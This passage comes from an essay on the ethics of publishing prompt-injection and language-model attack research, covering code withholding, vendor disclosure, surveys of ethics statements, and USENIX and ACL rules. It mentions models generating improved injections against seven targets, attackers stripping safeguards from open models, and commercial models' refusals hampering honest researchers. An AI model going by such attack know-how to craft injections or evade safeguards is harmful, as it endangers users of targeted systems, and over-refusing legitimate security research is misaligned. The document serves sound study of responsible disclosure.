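Whether withholding code prevents attacks overall can change even if both sides become equally fast. In the model's invented rates, early access adds 10 attacks a month and a defence prevents 30 a month. If withholding the code delays attackers by two months, it prevents 20 attacks. If it also delays the defence by half a month, it allows 15, for a net reduction of 5. If coding agents let both sides rebuild the code in three days, withholding it prevents 1 attack and allows 3, which is slightly more harm than good, but the choice matters much less than before. Authors can reduce the delay for defenders by giving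 vendors the code privately.

Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from coding agents. Commercial models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which hinders honest researchers as well as criminals. Criminals can switch to an open model with its safeguards removed, while a company's rules may forbid employees from doing so. But vendors can test their own products with far more computing power than most criminals can afford.

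Agents can also help invent attacks. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiment, models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek wrote the improved injections, and 284 of the 1,024 tasks eventually succeeded against all seven targets. An attacker with such a program may not need a paper, which makes *m* smaller for any method the program could find.

Some material, such as the *LLMail-Inject* data or a trained attacking model, is still hard to reproduce even with a coding agent, and an original idea may be hard to find by trial and error. Researchers who want to slow attackers down should therefore worry more about publishing such data, models and ideas than about publishing ordinary code. But withholding the idea would make the results even harder to check.

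### Measurements that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be how often attackers use a method before and after its publication. Authors could put a distinctive but harmless marker in each attack prompt they release, and companies that scan the web or their customers' email could look for the markers. Finding one in a real attack would show that someone had copied the release, but a careful attacker would rewrite the text, so finding none would be weaker evidence that nobody had used it. Investigators could also record where an intruder's method came from, as Bargury tried to do.

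A fairer comparison would assign delays at random. Willing authors would release their code either immediately or after six months, and researchers would count how many methods from each group turned up in real attacks. This would avoid the main weakness of the software comparison, but it would need more papers than any single conference could supply. If attackers used 5% of the methods released immediately and 2.5% of the delayed ones, the experiment would need about 900 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

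Researchers could much more easily measure how long withholding code delays people. They could give novices and experts a paper without its code, let them use coding agents, and record how long each person took to rebuild a working attack in a closed test environment. The same experiment with security staff at small companies would show how much the missing code slows defenders.

The arrival date of an effective defence is harder to measure, because vendors rarely publish what they changed or why. They could report when they received an attack, when they first trained or tested against it, and how far its success rate had fallen a month and a year later. They would also need to test attacks the researcher hadn't released, to show whether the defence worked against the method or only against the published examples.

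## Do ethics statements and ethics review change what researchers do?

Conferences try to influence how researchers handle dangerous findings by asking them to write about the ethics of their work and having reviewers judge it. Several studies have counted what authors write, but there is much less evidence on whether writing about ethics changes what they do, and an experiment on the ACM Code found no effect.

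### Eighty papers on language-model security

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Heather Lent of Aalborg University and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They searched the ACL's online archive for "security" along with terms for specific kinds of attack, such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion" (reconstructing private data from a model). They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid influencing the results. To check the sample's coverage, they followed citations from 11 widely cited papers and found about 200 security papers at the ACL's main venues. Seventy of these were already in the sample, so it covers roughly a third of the security papers at those venues.

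For each paper, they looked for an ethics section, read the introduction, limitations and conclusion, and then searched the whole text for "ethic" and its variants. They searched similarly for signs that the authors had contacted a vendor, and opened the code links to see what was there.

They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and some authors wrote that their work carried no risk, most often when presenting a defence. No paper reported coordinated disclosure. 36% had no usable public code, because the authors had released none, the link was broken or the repository held only an introductory file.

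None of the 80 papers in the sample reported disclosing its attack to a vendor. If 5% of papers in the field reported doing so, a random sample of 80 would include none of them less than 2% of the time. But a team that wrote to a vendor without mentioning it in the paper would be counted as not disclosing. Many of the papers also attacked old models such as BERT, or models the researchers had trained themselves, which left few if any vendors to warn. That can't be the whole explanation, because papers on OpenAI's models reported no disclosure either.

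The figure for code is harder to interpret. Lent and colleagues treat missing code as a failing because they think defenders need it, but someone who favours restricted release might see a few of the papers without code as careful. The study counts a paper as having no code whether the team withheld it after long thought or never got round to uploading it.

The survey is also only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because that was not one of its search terms. Its sample ends in 2024, before the ACL began requiring 30 days' notice, so it is best read as a baseline. Repeating the survey on papers published since April 2025 would show whether the rule has changed what authors report.

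### "Gray hat" research

Lent and colleagues compare most academic research on attacking language models to "gray hat" hacking. White hats attack systems with permission, usually for their owner, black hats are criminals, and gray hats break in without permission but intend to improve security. Most academics who attack language models have no mandate from the vendor and no direct accountability to the people an attack could hurt. With only the ACM Code to guide them, they rely on their own judgement.

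The comparison is a little unfair to someone who attacks an open model on a university computer. Lent and colleagues themselves note that security researchers don't normally need consent to test software on their own machines. The comparison fits better when the target is a commercial assistant that other people are using.

They advise authors to give vendors 60 to 90 days' notice and to report in the paper that they did so. For an open model, authors should at least try to alert its developer or the site that hosts it. Authors should release working code "when appropriate". Those who withhold it should explain why and ask themselves whether the paper ought to appear at all.

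This last suggestion goes too far, since a finding can be useful without the code. The rest is sensible, but Lent and colleagues recognise a practical difficulty. Their field rewards testing an attack on as many models as possible. Running those tests mostly takes computing power, but each extra vendor means more personal correspondence.

### Security researchers write less and disclose more

Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Most of these offered proofs, system designs or ways of finding flaws and reported no specific vulnerability, so the figure is less damning than it looks. Of all the papers, 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, and only 159 (14%) weighed risks against benefits.

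Researchers can evidently make a habit of writing about ethics without warning anyone about the attacks they study. Language researchers wrote about ethics more often than security researchers did (49% of papers against 27%), but none reported disclosure, while more than a fifth of the security papers mentioned it. The samples differ because the 80 language papers were all about attacks and defences, but that should have given the language researchers more to disclose, at least where a vendor existed.

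Custom seems to explain much of what authors write about ethics. Of the 116 security papers that involved human participants, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Reviewers expect a study of people to discuss consent and ethics approval, but they have no comparable expectation for most technical work.

Published papers also leave out some of the ethical decisions behind them. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas on ethical grounds. One wanted to re-create sophisticated cyberattacks but couldn't see how to do it on a university network. Another had changed a study that scanned the internet, because the scans might have crashed old equipment. A count of ethics sections would miss the first case and might miss the second. But people who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more conscientious than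 average.

### How authors justify releasing hacking tools

*On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 15 systems that use language models to break into computers. Most were meant to give companies a cheaper way to test their own defences. The papers on 13 of the systems mentioned ethics, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten teams released their code or other artefacts.

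The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders needed to prepare. A fifth of the teams wrote that their system was not yet good enough for real attacks. A few pointed out that attackers already used language models, or that others had released similar tools. People who release prompt injection attacks give much the same reasons.

Some of the reasons did not match the results. One team reported that its system at least partly succeeded in 9 of 10 simulated networks, and fully in 5, but wrote in its ethics section that the system's few capabilities limited the harm it could do. About half the papers described an isolated test environment as a precaution. Happe and Cito note that these environments mainly protect the researchers' own equipment. Isolation, like a harmless payload, makes the experiment safe but does not affect what other people do with the released material.

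Thinking about ethics also led teams to opposite decisions. One withheld its code because it thought the possible harm outweighed the benefits, and another released everything so that others could reproduce the work. Happe and Cito favor reporting particular vulnerabilities privately but releasing general tools, as security professionals commonly do. They are not neutral, since three of the papers they studied are their own and they released the code for all three. Their most useful recommendation, which doesn't depend on their preference for releasing tools, is that an ethics section should describe the same system, with the same abilities, as the results section.

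### An experiment on the ACM Code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the ACM Code affects decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM Code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

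Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from questions programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' answers on any scenario, among either students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at the Code did not change this result.

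The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more in any one scenario, and correcting for repeated tests raises that threshold. On the question about user data, 28% of the students who saw the Code chose the first option, compared with 44% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have influenced its answers. The result rules out a very large effect of reading the Code, but the effect could still be large enough to be useful.

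One scenario in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to write it. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a concrete case may influence people more than a principle. A researcher deciding whether to put a test attack in a public repository might learn more from what happened to Cline than from Principle 1.2.

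### The Menlo Report

Security researchers have their own ethics reference, the Menlo Report of 2012. It followed arguments over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals secretly control. The report sets out four principles and adapts the Belmont Report, a set of guidelines for biomedical research, because computing research can quickly harm many people who never enrolled in a study.

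- Respect for persons: obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable people.
- Beneficence: reduce harm, and weigh what remains against the benefits.
- Justice: share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: comply with the law and consider the wider public.

For the three researchers with 500 fruit pages, the Menlo Report's first two principles raise much the same considerations as the ACM Code. The principle of justice adds the question of who would bear the risk, which might include the customers of small vendors that nobody had warned. But the report also leaves researchers to decide how much weight to give each consideration.

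The Menlo Report's influence is limited. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 security papers and found that only 36 mentioned the report by name, although 251 contained reasoning that fitted its principles. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

### How ethics committees work

*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces how the same four conferences came to review ethics. The team analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call in 2013, and by 2017 all four had done so. In 2022 USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up research ethics committees.

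Interviewees linked the committees partly to a scandal at the University of Minnesota, where researchers had sent flawed code changes to the maintainers of Linux, without the maintainers' consent, to study whether such flaws could get past review. The IEEE symposium accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after protests. The university's ethics board had decided that the study didn't involve human subjects. Approval from such a board is therefore weak evidence that security research is ethical, particularly when the main danger comes from publication.

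At a conference with an ethics committee, ordinary reviewers flag papers that worry them. One or two committee members then read each flagged paper, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide. Reviewers who focus on technical matters may fail to flag a paper, so one interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample.

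Reviewers also depend on what authors tell them. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought reviewers could judge only whether authors had addressed ethics in writing, not whether they had behaved ethically. Another treated a poor explanation as an ethical problem in itself. Authors who write well therefore have an advantage that has little to do with how they treated people.

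Ethical standards also vary. One interviewee complained of colleagues who would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall but approve of breaching China's. Another said an American reviewer had objected to a study after wrongly assuming that the students in it shared rooms. Hantke and colleagues heard of a paper that one leading conference rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

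Many interviewees in both studies objected that review comes too late, because any harm from the experiment has already happened. The timing matters less for prompt injection than for most security research. If the researchers tested the attack on their own accounts, most of the danger comes from releasing it, and reviewers can still ask them to notify a vendor or withhold the working prompts. Hantke and colleagues report that authors can often fix a missing disclosure during review but can't undo the mistreatment of participants. Fixing the disclosure at that stage only works if the authors haven't already posted the attack online.

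Advice before a project starts would be better still. In *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review*, Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella present a short questionnaire for university ethics boards to use at that stage. It asks whether the research could reveal weaknesses in existing systems, whether it will involve other people's machines, and how the team will handle disclosure. Several questions cover the same risk, so the answer to one may reveal a careless "no" to another. The questionnaire is short because long forms tempt people to give whichever answers let them finish fastest. Reidsma and colleagues did not measure whether it changed any projects.

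There may be little demand for advice on ethics. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that answered authors' ethics questions before they submitted a paper. It closed because few people used it, and authors with the most serious ethical problems often hadn't realised they had any.

### The current rules at USENIX Security

USENIX Security required an ethics section in every submission for 2025, but many authors hadn't noticed. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

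For 2026, USENIX asked authors to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies and society at large, and to describe the possible harms and what they had done to reduce them. Authors had to give separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it. USENIX warned them not to pick the decision they wanted and then look for an argument to support it, and not to assume that an earlier paper's reasoning covered their own. It also expected them to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, unless they had convincing reasons for a different timetable. A paper risked rejection if its authors had not reported a vulnerability to anyone before submitting and could not justify the delay.

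USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the ethics section optional for 2027, though "strongly encouraged", and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established methods to need little discussion, so that authors and reviewers can focus on new or substantial risks.

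USENIX still has strict rules on artefacts. Every submission must include an appendix that explains how to get the artefacts or why the authors can't provide them. USENIX expects authors to make the artefacts public once it accepts the paper, but allows exceptions, including for "adversarial risk". Where possible, authors should still give the withheld material to reviewers in confidence. Sharing it this way partly answers the objection that nobody can check results without the attacks.

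| | USENIX Security 2027 | ACL venues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about ethics | Optional section | Optional section, compulsory checklist |
| Warning vendors | Before submission, under the 2026 guidelines that authors are encouraged to consult | At least 30 days before publication, for new attacks |
| Releasing artefacts | Expected, with reasons for any exception | Required only if the authors promise it |

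Under the USENIX rules, a team that withholds its attack code has to explain why, but a team that releases it doesn't have to discuss the risk unless a reviewer asks. The ACL at least requires every author to answer a checklist question about risks.

USENIX and the ACL differ less on warning vendors than they appear to. Authors who warned a vendor on the day they submitted to USENIX in August 2026 would give it at least 142 days before the conference published the paper. But USENIX allows authors to post a preprint or announce a vulnerability publicly during review. The ACL's 30-day minimum is harder to avoid because it also applies to preprints.

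### Formality or reflection?

Critics of ethics statements can point to researchers' own accounts of how they write them. Some of the people Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed start every paper from a template that includes an ethics section. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write it. A senior one compared strict requirements to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords. One group's papers also affirm the ACM and ACL codes in nearly identical wording.

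Supporters reply that having to write the section makes researchers think before they publish. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, and more than half found that it helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and has built on that thinking since. There is also a good argument for asking everybody, since the people who write the most troubling papers often don't see that ethics applies to them.

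Both sides describe something real, but the supporters' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion, because someone can reflect sincerely and then release exactly what they had planned to. The abandoned projects are better evidence that ethical concerns change research. But those researchers acted long before they had a statement to write, and requiring one might do nothing for people who don't share their concern.

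The critics are probably right about a statement that merely affirms a code. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, and there is no good evidence that it changes a decision. The critics are less convincing about questions whose answers someone could check, such as which vendors the authors told, when they told them and what the vendors did. Authors can't honestly copy those answers from another paper, and those who have told nobody must either admit it or tell someone. The ACL's rule that authors record their contacts with developers requires this kind of answer, though nobody has yet measured its effect.

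### A study that would decide it

USENIX has dropped its requirement, which makes a rough test possible. Researchers could compare the attack papers from 2026 and 2027 and ask vendors whether and when the authors had warned them. If the ethics sections got shorter while vendors heard from authors as often as before, that would support the critics. This evidence would not be conclusive, because reviewers still ask about ethics and authors may keep up a habit they formed under the old rule.

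A randomised trial would be more convincing, and it would have to begin when projects do. Universities or funders could register planned attack studies and randomly assign each team to one of three groups. Teams in the first group would write nothing about ethics, those in the second would sign a statement that they followed the ACM Code, and those in the third would answer specific questions about who could be hurt, which vendors they would warn and what they might withhold. Registering every project at the start would let the trial's organisers count those that teams changed or abandoned.

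If 40% of teams would normally warn a vendor and the specific questions raised this to 55%, the trial would need about 170 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the teams that answered questions behaved no differently from those that wrote nothing, the critics would have a strong case. Independent experts, unaware of which group a team was in, would also have to judge whether its decisions had improved, because a team that became nervous and withheld a harmless test set would have changed its behaviour without protecting anyone.
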